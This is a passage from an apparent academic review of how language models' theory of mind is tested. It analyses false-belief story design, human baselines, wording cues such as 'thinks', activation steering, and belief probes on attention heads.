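The first view draws on an idea from developmental psychology. A child who has an ability may still fail a test of it because the story is hard to remember or a response is hard to hold back. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra challenges task demands. They are different from the difficulty of the problem itself. Larger numbers make a sum harder but still test arithmetic, whereas turning the sum into a story about shopping also requires reading comprehension.

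Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, measuring each ability with a more demanding and a less demanding method. In the more demanding test of grammar, for example, they asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the less demanding one, they checked which sentence the model treated as more probable. Models generally scored higher with the less demanding method. Hu and Frank predicted that the extra demands would lower smaller models' scores more, and found a statistically significant effect of this kind in three of the four areas they tested, none of which was theory of mind. In one model that they followed through training, the less demanding method also detected abilities earlier.

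Hu and colleagues apply the argument to altered false-belief stories. Ullman, who devised the alterations, is one of the three authors. They expect that as models improve, testers will write stories with more characters, longer texts or more physical reasoning, and that these stories will increasingly test how well a model copes with the added complexity.

They also worry that putting a scene into words adds cues. A child watching puppets sees the whole scene and can ignore most of it, but readers assume a writer mentions things for a reason. If the popcorn story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may infer that she has to rely on the label. In one of Shapira and colleagues' items, a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly" its label reads "video files". Those words suggest someone is about to be confused, even though the engineer's boss then tells her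 to ignore the label. People who know they are taking a test may be better than models at disregarding such hints.

The larger study by Strachan and colleagues clearly shows how a task's demands can hide an ability. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as an error. Only two of 349 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake of saying that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could draw the inference even though it tended not to commit to it when asked directly.

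LLaMA2-70B shows the opposite problem. It beat people on the original question, but the right answer there is always that the speaker did not know. Strachan and colleagues then wrote matched stories. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion and says she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there, unaware that Michael was that boy. In the other, she asks him, "Do you still write poetry?", which implies that she recognises him. They concluded from these tests that LLaMA2-70B's lead was illusory and possibly came from a tendency to assume that people don't know things.

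Changing the question about Lisa in the curtains example gave GPT-4 no new information about her, so it still had to infer what she knew. That result is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability. In the ice cream example, telling the model that Anna recognises what is inside makes the inference for it, so the jump to 90% in SCALPEL is better evidence that the model was missing that step.

The pattern across models points the same way. On Hu and Frank's account, the weaker model should usually benefit more when a demand goes away. In SCALPEL the stronger one did. With *p* for accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the sentence about recognising the contents multiplied them by

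(0.896 / 0.104) ÷ (0.204 / 0.796) ≈ 34

for GPT-4 and

(0.543 / 0.457) ÷ (0.221 / 0.779) ≈ 4

for GPT-3.5. Two models cannot settle the matter, and Pi and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked other necessary inferences too. But the pattern is not the one Hu and Frank found.

Whether the missing step belongs to theory of mind depends partly on how one describes it. Keller and Eisenmann class what Pi and colleagues spelled out as implications of a "world model", which makes the failures sound like ignorance of physical facts. That description fits the step from "transparent" to "visible", but stating this step did not help. Stating the step from seeing something to knowing what it is helped most. Pi and colleagues consider such inferences arguably crucial to theory of mind, and research on children supports them. Fabricius and his co-authors think children who do not yet understand belief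 use perceptual access reasoning, whose first rule is that someone who sees a thing knows about it. This rule about minds is so basic that it is hard to treat it as unrelated to theory of mind.

GPT-4's failures on these stories are therefore evidence against its theory of mind, but they don't show that it lacked the rule entirely. Most people who answered "chest" in the transparent version of the cat story would presumably agree, if asked, that John can see a cat in a transparent plastic box. Respondents can fail to make an inference they are capable of making. Testers could check for this by asking "Can Anna see the ice cream?" in a separate chat. If a model answers yes but still completes the sentence with "jam", it has the relevant fact but does not apply it to Anna's belief.

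How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept that the harshest standard may be right for a product whose mistakes about people could cause emotional or physical harm. Such a mistake can harm users even if an auxiliary demand caused it. A researcher who wants to know what a model can represent has more reason to remove the demands one by one.

### Checking an item before using it

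Testers should collect human answers before they score any model. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* set an early example by giving people and GPT-3 the same passages and the same sentence to complete, on the grounds that people are rarely perfect at false-belief tasks. The number of people matters. If a share *p* of *n* people give the expected answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

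1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 60% of 50 people give the expected answer, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so it may not be the majority answer in the wider population. If 90% give it, the margin is about 8 points, which is small enough to show that most people read the story as intended.

Giving each person only one story, as Strachan and colleagues did, prevents one version from influencing answers to another. But it also makes it impossible to calculate human pair accuracy, the share of people who pass both stories in a pair. If 80% of one group pass the first story and 80% of another group pass the second, anywhere from 60% to 80% of people could pass both. A further group should therefore answer both stories, with unrelated ones in between.

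The story should state that the character looks, and at what. "Looks around the room" was not enough for most people in the "on" stories. A safer pair would have John come home and look at a closed chest and a closed box, both made of glass in one story and of wood in the other. The question could be "After looking at them, where does John think the cat is?" John looks in both stories, the question specifies the time, and only the material differs. Neither story should include the sentence about John not knowing what happened, or words such as "confusingly" that hint at a mistake.

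A story that states too much, such as that John "recognises that the cat is in the box", hardly tests whether a model can work out what he sees. SCALPEL suggests keeping several versions, each more explicit than the last, and reporting a score for each. The first version on which a model succeeds indicates which step it was missing.

Items on which people disagree should not count towards an accuracy score. Testers can drop them, or report them separately and compare how often models and people choose each answer. If most people agree on an answer other than the expected one, as with the transparent containers, reversing the answer key would be premature. It is better to ask people to explain their choice, reword whatever misled them and test the new version on a different group. If the item still fails and the tester drops it, the other story in the pair can't count towards the pair score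 either, but it can still be scored on its own.

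## Rewordings that should leave the belief unchanged

GPT-3.5 got only one of the two sentences about Sam and the transparent bag wrong, though Ullman reported in the first version of his paper that it got both wrong. He traced the other error to an extra space that switched the model's answer from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

The space moved each word's probability by less than 20 percentage points, which changed the answer only because the two words were already close in probability. On the direct sentence, where "chocolate" was much more probable, a shift of that size would not have changed the answer.

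A tester who used only answer-changing perturbations could mistake this instability for competence. For example, a model might memorise the original popcorn story and switch to the other answer whenever the text differs in any way. It would pass the versions with the transparent bag, the friend's warning and the label Sam wrote herself, because the right answer to all three is "popcorn". But it would also switch to "popcorn" if the tester only renamed Sam, which would be wrong because a new name doesn't change her belief.

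Comparing two rates distinguishes such a model from one that tracks beliefs. For stories that a model originally answers correctly, let *c* be the share of answer-changing edits after which it switches to the other answer, and *k* the share of answer-preserving edits after which it does so. The difference *c* − *k* is zero both for the memorising model, which has *c* = *k* = 1, and for a model that ignores every edit, which has *c* = *k* = 0. The difference reaches 1 only if the model switches whenever the belief changes and never otherwise.

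Answer-preserving edits are also easier to make in bulk. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reports that it is hard to specify a general procedure that changes a text's meaning and also supplies the new right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that answer-preserving edits don't need an answer key, because the tester only compares the model's two answers with each other. Testers can therefore still use the disputed stories in which the cat sits on top of the box. People disagree about where John will look, but renaming him Maria shouldn't change the answer.

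The main difficulty is confirming that an edit preserves the answer. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a check of several common editing techniques in which a significant portion of the edited texts had a different right answer, or one that human raters disagreed about. In belief stories, a new wording can also make the answer easier to guess without changing any of the events.

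### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

The stories in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* can be used to measure such hints. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Each of the 12 scenarios varies four features, with two settings for each.

| Feature | Settings | Should the belief answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state | Sean watches Anna move the book, or is out of the room | yes |
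| Final sentence | "Sean thinks the book is in the…" or "Sean goes to get the book from the…" | no |
| Place mentioned first | starting place or final place | no |
| Place mentioned last | starting place or final place | no |

Combining the four features gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of each scenario, or 192 stories. They contain 96 pairs that differ only in knowledge state and 288 that differ only in one of the other three features, so the same set tests for both kinds of failure.

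For the human baseline, 1,156 people recruited online each read one story and filled in the last word. They were then asked where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers dropped 513 people who got either location wrong and another 30 for other reasons. The remaining 613 gave the belief answer 82.7% of the time across true-belief and false-belief stories combined.

The model in that study, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, scored 74.5%. People outscored it only when those who failed the check questions were excluded. With them included, accuracy among everyone who named one of the two places was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions seem reasonable, since three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that those people were not paying attention. But the 82.7% figure therefore describes attentive readers,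 who were still wrong about one time in six.

GPT-3 also responded to features that should not have mattered. The researchers measured its preference in log odds, which are

ln P(starting place) − ln P(final place)

Mentioning the starting place first raised GPT-3's log odds of the starting place by 1.32, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. Which place was mentioned last had no significant effect. The wording of the final sentence had a larger effect. Using "goes to get" instead of "thinks" lowered the log odds by 2.93, dividing the odds by about 19. GPT-3 leaned towards the starting place after "thinks" and towards the final place after "goes to get".

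### The same stories on 17 open models

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the 192 stories to 17 models that anyone can download and inspect, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained mainly to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions or to reason. A model's answer was the place to which it assigned the higher probability.

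They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affects the log odds of a correct answer. Under the regression model, each interval below has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Change | Effect on log odds of a correct answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One billion more parameters | +0.05 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| "Goes to get" instead of "thinks" | −1.11 | −1.40 to −0.84 |
| Further effect of "goes to get" when the belief is true | +2.07 | 1.70 to 2.46 |
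| Instruction-tuned instead of base model | +0.33 | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Reasoning instead of base model | +0.74 | 0.10 to 1.39 |

Under the usual coding for such a regression, the −1.11 for "goes to get" would apply only to false-belief stories, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe it as a general disadvantage. The effect on true-belief stories would be −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96. On that reading, "goes to get" cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third when Sean is mistaken and multiplies them by about 2.6 when he is right. "Thinks" instead helps on false-belief stories and hurts on true-belief ones.

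Model size has a similarly uneven effect. Larger models did much better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would have shown steady progress.

Instruction tuning slightly weakened the influence of the final sentence by improving answers to false-belief stories that end with "goes to get" (+0.37, interval 0.02 to 0.72). Reasoning training strengthened that influence, lowering the log odds on the same stories by 1.09 (0.24 to 1.93) and on true-belief stories by 0.93 (0.11 to 1.73), despite the overall gain in the table.

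This seems to conflict with de Haan and colleagues, who found reasoning models more robust to altered stories. But de Haan's models wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word. The Kouwenhoven result is therefore about the effect of reasoning training on a model's immediate prediction, and the wide intervals leave the size of that effect uncertain. The effect is in the same direction as the change in o3-mini, which became better on false beliefs and worse on true ones as it reasoned for longer.

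### How the pattern develops during training

OLMo 2, one of the model families, comes with its training data and copies saved throughout training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data and found none of the 192 stories. They tested 50 saved copies of each model size from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The scores below, each based on 48 stories, are from the end of that stage, before any training to follow instructions.

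| Belief | Final sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False | "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True | "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True | "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

The 13-billion-parameter model could look very good or very poor depending on which stories a tester chose. With "thinks", it was right on 94% of false-belief stories and 19% of true-belief ones. Since there are only two possible answers, it must have named the object's starting place in 94% of the false-belief stories and 81% of the true-belief ones. Whether Sean saw the move therefore changed how often the model gave that answer by only about 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", the difference was 44 points, although the false-belief score was much lower.

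By the same arithmetic, the wording influenced answers more than the belief did in two of the models. In the 13-billion model, changing the final sentence shifted the share of starting-place answers by 55 points on average, and changing what Sean knew shifted it by 28. In the 7-billion model, the figures were 42 and 15. The belief mattered more only in the 32-billion model, with 46 points against 27 for the wording. The smallest model hardly responded to either.

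Scores on true-belief and false-belief stories diverged during pre-training, so the models must have learned the pattern from text. Later training on example responses, and on preferences between pairs of responses, mostly raised the smaller models' false-belief scores. It did little to raise true-belief scores, and lowered them for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate words such as "thinks" with stories about mistaken people. Although the 192 stories were not in the training data, others in the Sally–Anne format may well have been. The researchers recommend training a model on text without any such stories, which would show whether ordinary uses of "thinks" are enough to produce the effect.

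### Adding and subtracting "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether they could produce the effect inside a model without changing the text. They used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Their model was the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, and they proceeded as follows:

1. They took pairs of stories that differed only in the final sentence, one with "thinks" and one with "goes to get".
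2. They ran the model on both and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, in layers 8 to 16.
3. They subtracted the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" activations. The differences gave them a "think" vector for each layer.
4. They ran the model again on each story and added the vector to its activations in one version of the run and subtracted it in another.
5. They compared the model's accuracy with and without steering.

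If *h* is the original list of activations and *v* the vector, the model continued from

*h* + λ*v*

with λ = 1 for adding and λ = −1 for subtracting. For each scenario they built the vector from the other 11, so that it could not carry information about that scenario's places or people.

If the vector captures the effect of "thinks", adding it should push answers towards the starting place, which raises accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on true-belief ones. Subtracting it should do the reverse. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12, with these results:

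| Belief | Final sentence | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | better | worse |
| False | "thinks" | worse | worse |
| True | "goes to get" | worse | better |
| True | "thinks" | little change | better |

Six of the eight results go in the predicted direction. Both exceptions come from adding "thinks" to stories that already contain it. Accuracy on the false-belief stories in this group was already near its maximum, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the redundant addition disrupted the model.

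Unlike the comparison of scores, the experiment shows that this difference in activations can change the answer while the words stay the same. It is less clear that the difference is about thinking, because "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the" also differ in grammar, in the preposition just before the answer, and in whether they describe a state or an action. The vector contains all of these differences. "Sean says the book is in the" would be a closer comparison. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two verbs and propose adding "believe" and "assume". They did not check whether steering affects answers to plain factual questions about the stories.

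### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Strictly speaking, "Jane thinks that Bill bought bread" leaves open whether he did. Linguists call verbs like "think" and "believe" non-factive because they entail neither the truth nor the falsity of what follows (*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, 2023). "Know" is factive, so anyone who writes "Jane knows that Bill bought bread" takes for granted that he did.

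People nonetheless often hear a hint in "thinks". Leahy (2014), in *Counterfactual Antipresuppositions and Local Maximize Presupposition*, gives the example of a man who, when asked why Betty won't kiss him, replies, "She thinks I have a girlfriend." The listener concludes that he has no girlfriend. Following the linguist Emmanuel Chemla, Leahy explains the conclusion in steps:

1. The man could have said "knows" but chose the weaker "thinks". So either he doesn't believe he has a girlfriend, or he doesn't expect the listener to take his word for it.
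2. He is obviously an authority on the matter, which rules out the second possibility.
3. He must have an opinion about it. Since he doesn't believe that he has a girlfriend, he believes that he has none.
4. His opinion on this is reliable, so he has none.

This kind of hint, called an antipresupposition, disappears when one of the assumptions fails. If Sue looks through her purse and says, "I think I have a quarter in here somewhere," nobody concludes that she has no quarter. The third step fails because she has not made up her mind whether she has one.

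A storyteller meets all the conditions because they have just told the reader where the book is. If Sean is right, the storyteller could write "Sean knows the book is in the basket". Choosing "thinks" instead suggests that he is wrong, so the reader should complete the sentence with the place where the book is not. The simplest shortcut gives the same answer, but here it comes from an ordinary convention of English. This explanation resembles the pragmatic account of why children fail true-belief controls.

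The hint that Sean is mistaken is not part of the meaning of "thinks", since one can write "Sean thinks the book is in the basket, and he is right" without contradiction. A few verbs do include the mistake in their meaning, although they seem to be rarer than factive verbs. Sander (2025) argues in *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives* that the German "wähnen" was one such verb as the philosopher Gottlob Frege and his contemporaries used it.

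"Goes to get the book from the" also favours one answer. It reads most naturally when the book is in the place named, so it biases the completion towards the real location. GPT-3 leaned in opposite directions after "thinks" and "goes to get", as expected if both wordings carry a hint. Because every story in the battery ends with one or the other, the results measure the difference between the two wordings, but not how far each is from neutral.

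### People respond to the wording too

If the effect comes from a convention of English, it should also show up in people's answers. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found it in the 613 human answers. "Goes to get" lowered the log odds of naming the starting place by 1.02 (standard error 0.27), which means the odds were nearly three times as high with "thinks".

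They ran the same analysis on 41 open models from five families. The models' coefficients ranged from −11.67 to +1.5, and the median, −1.08, was almost the same as the human figure. The effect was stronger in larger models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found it about equally strong at all sizes, but they tested fewer models.

People and models differ much more in how they respond to the character's belief. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 of the 41 models (34%) gave significantly different answers depending on whether the character saw the move, all in the right direction. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best models, variants of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached about 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 and well below the human 82.7%.

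Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect. The researchers separately tested seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy was only 58–73%. Larger models are therefore more likely to be sensitive to what a character knows, but these seven were still less accurate than humans.

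Another rewording in the study had hardly any effect. The researchers gave the 21 instruction-tuned models a question ("Where does David think the wine is?") instead of only an unfinished sentence. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. Both forms contain "think", so the hint was the same.

### What word prediction leaves unexplained

These models can also serve as a baseline for studying people. A model that has only learned to predict words provides an estimate of how much a story's wording alone favors one ending over another. If people's answers depended only on the wording, knowing whether Sean saw the move would not improve predictions based on that estimate. Researchers test this by predicting people's answers from the model's estimate, with and without the character's knowledge state, and checking whether including it improves the fit.

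This was true of all 41 models. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with GPT-3's estimates by calculating how much of the story-to-story variation in people's answers each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Control features, such as which place comes first | about 3% |
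| Control features and GPT-3's log odds | about 33% |
| Control features and knowledge state | 65.5% |
| All of these | about 66% |

GPT-3's word predictions explained about half as much of the variation in people's answers as knowledge state did, and the two together explained almost no more than knowledge state alone. People's answers thus depended heavily on what Sean had seen, and GPT-3's predictions captured only part of that dependence.

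The overlap doesn't show that people rely on word patterns, because a model that had learned from text to track beliefs would also predict people's answers. "Word prediction" here covers whatever a model can learn from text, possibly including belief tracking. The GPT-3 model used, text-davinci-002, is also not a pure example of word prediction because it had some training in following instructions. The paper recommends base models for this purpose.

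The negative result could also be overturned. None of the 41 models tested fully accounted for the human answers, but a single model that did would show that learning from text can be enough. The researchers left out the strongest commercial models because too little is known about their training. The results do already show that learning from text can produce the influence of "thinks", since many of the models show it at least as strongly as people do.

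### When a rewording carries information

A wording is neutral if a writer would be just as likely to use it for a character who is right as for one who is mistaken. By Bayes' rule, a reader who meets a particular wording should update as follows:

odds that Sean is mistaken, after reading it = odds before × P(wording | mistaken) / P(wording | right)

The last fraction is 1 for an extra space, a change of name, or "hamper" instead of "basket", so any change in the answer is an error. It is above 1 for "thinks" and probably below 1 for "goes to get".

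A wording that carries a hint can still preserve the answer if the events of the story leave little doubt. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Sean knows where the book is because he watched Anna move it. If "thinks" triples the odds that he is mistaken, they rise from 1:99 to 3:99, and the reader should still be 97% sure. In OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong answer on true-belief stories by about 37. People also notice this hint, but the model gave it far more weight than the events.

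When the events leave real doubt, the same hint can justifiably change the answer. If readers are evenly split over whether John has noticed the cat on top of the box, a hint that triples the odds that he is mistaken raises that probability from 50% to 75%. Changing John's name in such a story therefore preserves the answer, but changing "will look for" to "thinks" may not.

Testers can measure how strongly a wording hints at the book's real location by showing people the final sentence without the story and asking where the book really is. If "Sean thinks the book is in the box" and an alternative wording lead to different guesses, the two are not interchangeable. A test can still use both if each occurs equally often with true and false beliefs and the tester reports the scores for each wording separately. The same applies to the texts used to train a probe.

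## What existing belief probes were trained and tested on

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) trained probes on model activations from the BigToM stories, which were built to test models' answers. Most later belief probes follow this design, which rules out some shortcuts but not others.

### Two stories and two statements

In one pair, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. The two stories differ only in the last sentence, where Noor either "sees" or "does not see" the swap. Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains, then recorded the model's activations at the final token. Each combination of story and statement has two correct outputs, one for each of two separate probes.

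| Last sentence | Statement | True according to Noor? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and trained probes on every attention head, the part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A protagonist probe had to match the third column and a reality probe the fourth. A joint probe had to pick the correct row out of four.

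Averaged over 100 random splits, the best head in Mistral reached 97.8% accuracy on the reality target, 78.3% on the protagonist target and 79.0% on the joint task, where guessing gives 25%. The reality target could be predicted from many heads. Most heads did no better than guessing on the protagonist target, and those that did better were in the middle layers.

Every story appears with both statements, so the simplest shortcuts do not work. A protagonist probe that only detects "does not see" is right half the time, as is one that always gives the opposite of reality.

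### What a probe can get from two separate facts

A little algebra shows what else the design rules out. Let *v* be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if not, and *r* be +1 if the statement is true in fact and −1 if not. The protagonist's target is then their product:

*p* = *v* × *r*

If a head stored *v* and *r* separately, a linear probe could only compute a weighted sum, *w*₁*v* + *w*₂*r* + *b*. To classify every row of the table correctly, this sum would have to be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. Adding the conditions for the first and last rows gives *b* > 0, and adding those for the middle rows gives *b* < 0. These contradict each other, so the probe can classify at most three of the four rows correctly.

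Zhu and colleagues also used that 75% ceiling as the baseline for their best heads, and the top head's 78.3% is only just above it. But a probe that got three of the four rows right would score 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other, whereas the best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones. These two scores are the strongest evidence in the study, and they suggest that the head carries information that already combines what Noor saw with what is true.

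The combination could still be shallow, because the rule "take whether the statement is true, and reverse it if the last sentence contains 'not'" gets all four rows right without representing anything about Noor. The rule would fail if the coworker phoned her about the swap, or if she later saw the almond milk through a transparent carton. Zhu and colleagues tested neither kind of story.

The joint probe is weaker evidence, even though 79% looks more impressive against a baseline of 25%. It can give each row the score

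*v*₀*v* + *r*₀*r*

where *v*₀ and *r*₀ are that row's own values. The correct row scores 2 and the others 0 or −2, so two facts stored separately are enough for a perfect result. Zhu and colleagues also report higher accuracy from a nonlinear probe, but such a probe can do the multiplication itself.

The reality probe could also rely on shortcuts. The swap happens in both stories, so almond milk is always the real content, and it is also the last milk named. In many other BigToM stories the event is a mishap: coral is damaged, tomatoes are crushed, a projector loses power. A probe could do well on those by detecting whether the statement describes something that has gone wrong. An accuracy of 97.8% therefore doesn't establish that the head tracks reality in general.

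### Steering with the probes' weights

Zhu and colleagues then added multiples of a probe's weights to the activations of the 16 most accurate heads while the model answered questions about new BigToM stories. These are the results for the question of what the protagonist believes:

| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
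|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true according to the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction from the protagonist probe, which was more likely to represent belief, had almost no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong reality signal masked it. The direction in the last row had a large effect, but it comes from the joint probe and corresponds to a combination that occurs only after "does not see". Adding it may simply make the model treat every story as a false-belief story.

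DeepSeek's results fit that explanation well. It gained 27 points on false beliefs and lost 10 on true ones, and its pair accuracy rose by one point. Mistral's pair accuracy nearly doubled, so steering did help it distinguish the two stories in its answers. It may already have had the relevant information but too often answered with what was actually true in the story. Grading also exaggerates the gain slightly, because at least two of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected had originally stated the right belief next to the wrong letter.

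Two transfer tests show that the effect doesn't depend on the phrase "does not see". One used BigToM's hardest condition, in which Noor's next action is the only clue to her belief. The same direction raised Mistral's false-belief score from 22% to 38% but lowered its true-belief score from 91% to 73%, which again looks like a general shift towards false-belief answers. For the other test, Zhu and colleagues applied the direction unchanged to ToMi, where characters miss events by leaving the room. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on false-belief questions and from 66.0% to 67.9% on all questions. They don't report accuracy on ToMi's true-belief questions separately, so the same shift could explain this result too.

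They also trained new probes on ToMi, and the heads that did well there were mostly the ones that did well on BigToM (a correlation of 0.86). The same heads therefore seem to matter for both datasets, even though ToMi's sentences look quite different.

### Twelve models and four changes to the prompt

Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues extended the design in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), later published as *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). They also used BigToM, but probed all the activations at each layer instead of single attention heads. They tested six versions of Meta's Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six of Pythia, an open model family, with 70 million to 12 billion.

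Probes could easily read reality from every model, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia. They were less accurate on the protagonist's belief, at around 80% for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters and 60% for the largest Pythia. Chat training helped small models most. At each model's best layer, accuracy was higher in the chat versions of Llama-2 than in the base versions, by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion.

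Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompt in four ways:

| Change | Accuracy for the protagonist's belief |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | generally lower |
| A second statement from an unrelated story, such as "The water valve is closed" | lower in all the Llama-2 models |
| "In the end," before the statement | generally lower |
| An added sentence giving Noor's belief before the swap | higher |

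Reality probes stayed at about 95% or above throughout. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent reality robustly, but that their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

Adding random tokens or "In the end," shouldn't change the answer, so the drops they caused show a real weakness. The unrelated statement is a less fair test, because the probe reads the final token, which now belongs to a sentence about a valve. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers retrained the probes for each new prompt. If they did, the information became harder to extract; if not, it may only have moved to a different direction. None of the four changes alters what Noor knows, so they can't show whether a probe relies on the word "not".

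Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the targets at random to rule out spurious patterns, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. But no classifier can predict random targets on new items, so a probe that used "not" as a cue for reversing the truth of the statement would also fall to chance. They also compressed the activations to a few dimensions and kept most of the accuracy. That makes memorisation by an oversized probe less likely, but a shortcut can also take up few dimensions.

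The wording of the statement varies within the paper. One figure uses "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", as Zhu and colleagues did, while the sample prompts use "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". With the second wording, the protagonist's target is just whether the sentence is true, so a probe for truth in general could match it.

Their steering method used no probes. They averaged the difference in activations between correct and incorrect completions and added it back, which raised pair accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter chat model from 47% to 91%. Some of the other results need caution:

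- For several models, the reported true-belief, false-belief and pair scores come from different steering strengths or layers, so they don't describe one steered model.
- Bortoletto and colleagues report that steering also helped on control stories without a relevant event. All 24 of those scores are identical to the ordinary true-belief scores, so the table probably repeats them.
- Four unsteered models scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, false beliefs and pairs in all three tasks. A model that always picked the same letter would do this if the correct letter were the same in both stories of each pair. Pair accuracy then no longer penalises a model for ignoring the story.

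### When a pair is split between training and testing

The protagonist probes scored below chance in the early layers. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and found that accuracy returned to chance when they stopped training after fewer than ten steps. They add that Zhu and colleagues' released code raises any score below 50% to 50%.

Overfitting to random quirks should leave a probe's accuracy near 50%, not below it. Accuracy consistently below 50% would be expected if the two stories of a pair were split between the training and test sets. For example, a probe might be trained on "almond milk" after the story in which Noor does not see the swap, then tested on "almond milk" after the story in which she does. The activations in early layers would be nearly the same because they barely reflect the difference between the stories. The probe would then repeat the target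 it learned, which is wrong for Noor because the two stories have opposite targets.

The same memorisation helps probes for reality, because the statement is actually true after both stories. Splitting pairs between training and test sets would therefore raise scores for reality and lower them for the protagonist. This could account for some of the gap that Bortoletto and colleagues interpret as robustness for reality and brittleness for the protagonist. Neither paper reports keeping pairs together. If they were split, the 80% in the middle layers is more impressive than it looks, because those probes reached it even though memorisation lowered their scores.

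### Probes for models that process video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, repeated the per-head design on two models that accept video, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. They generated 1,296 short videos with accompanying text, in which two characters move around three rooms. In a false-belief story, a closed door hides an event from the protagonist, and the video of the protagonist's view masks everything behind the door. In a true-belief story, the protagonist's view is the same as the full view.

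They found that a probe could read the correct answer from many heads in the middle and later layers. But their targets label an item incorrect if it has either the wrong viewpoint or the wrong belief, so a probe could score well on a head that represents only the viewpoint.

Li and colleagues also used a small validation set, 37 of their 148 samples. If 1,000 heads carried no information and their predictions were independent, the best would still score about 76% on 37 items. All the stories come from 27 maps, with 48 stories per map, so a random split puts the same rooms in both the training and validation sets. The probing also worked on MMToM-QA, a set of household videos, but Li and colleagues point out that the videos don't reveal whether a character has seen an object.

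*CARD* (2026) splits its data more carefully. It uses one set of its 444 scenarios, which are about lever operators and a traveller, to train probes for belief, intent and knowledge and to select the 56 best heads, and keeps the rest for evaluation. The probes use the difference between a head's activations for two opposed statements about the same scene, which removes much of what the scene contributes. But the layouts in both sets belong to one family, and the true-belief and false-belief versions differ in where the protagonist stands and what it can see from there, so a probe could learn those positions.

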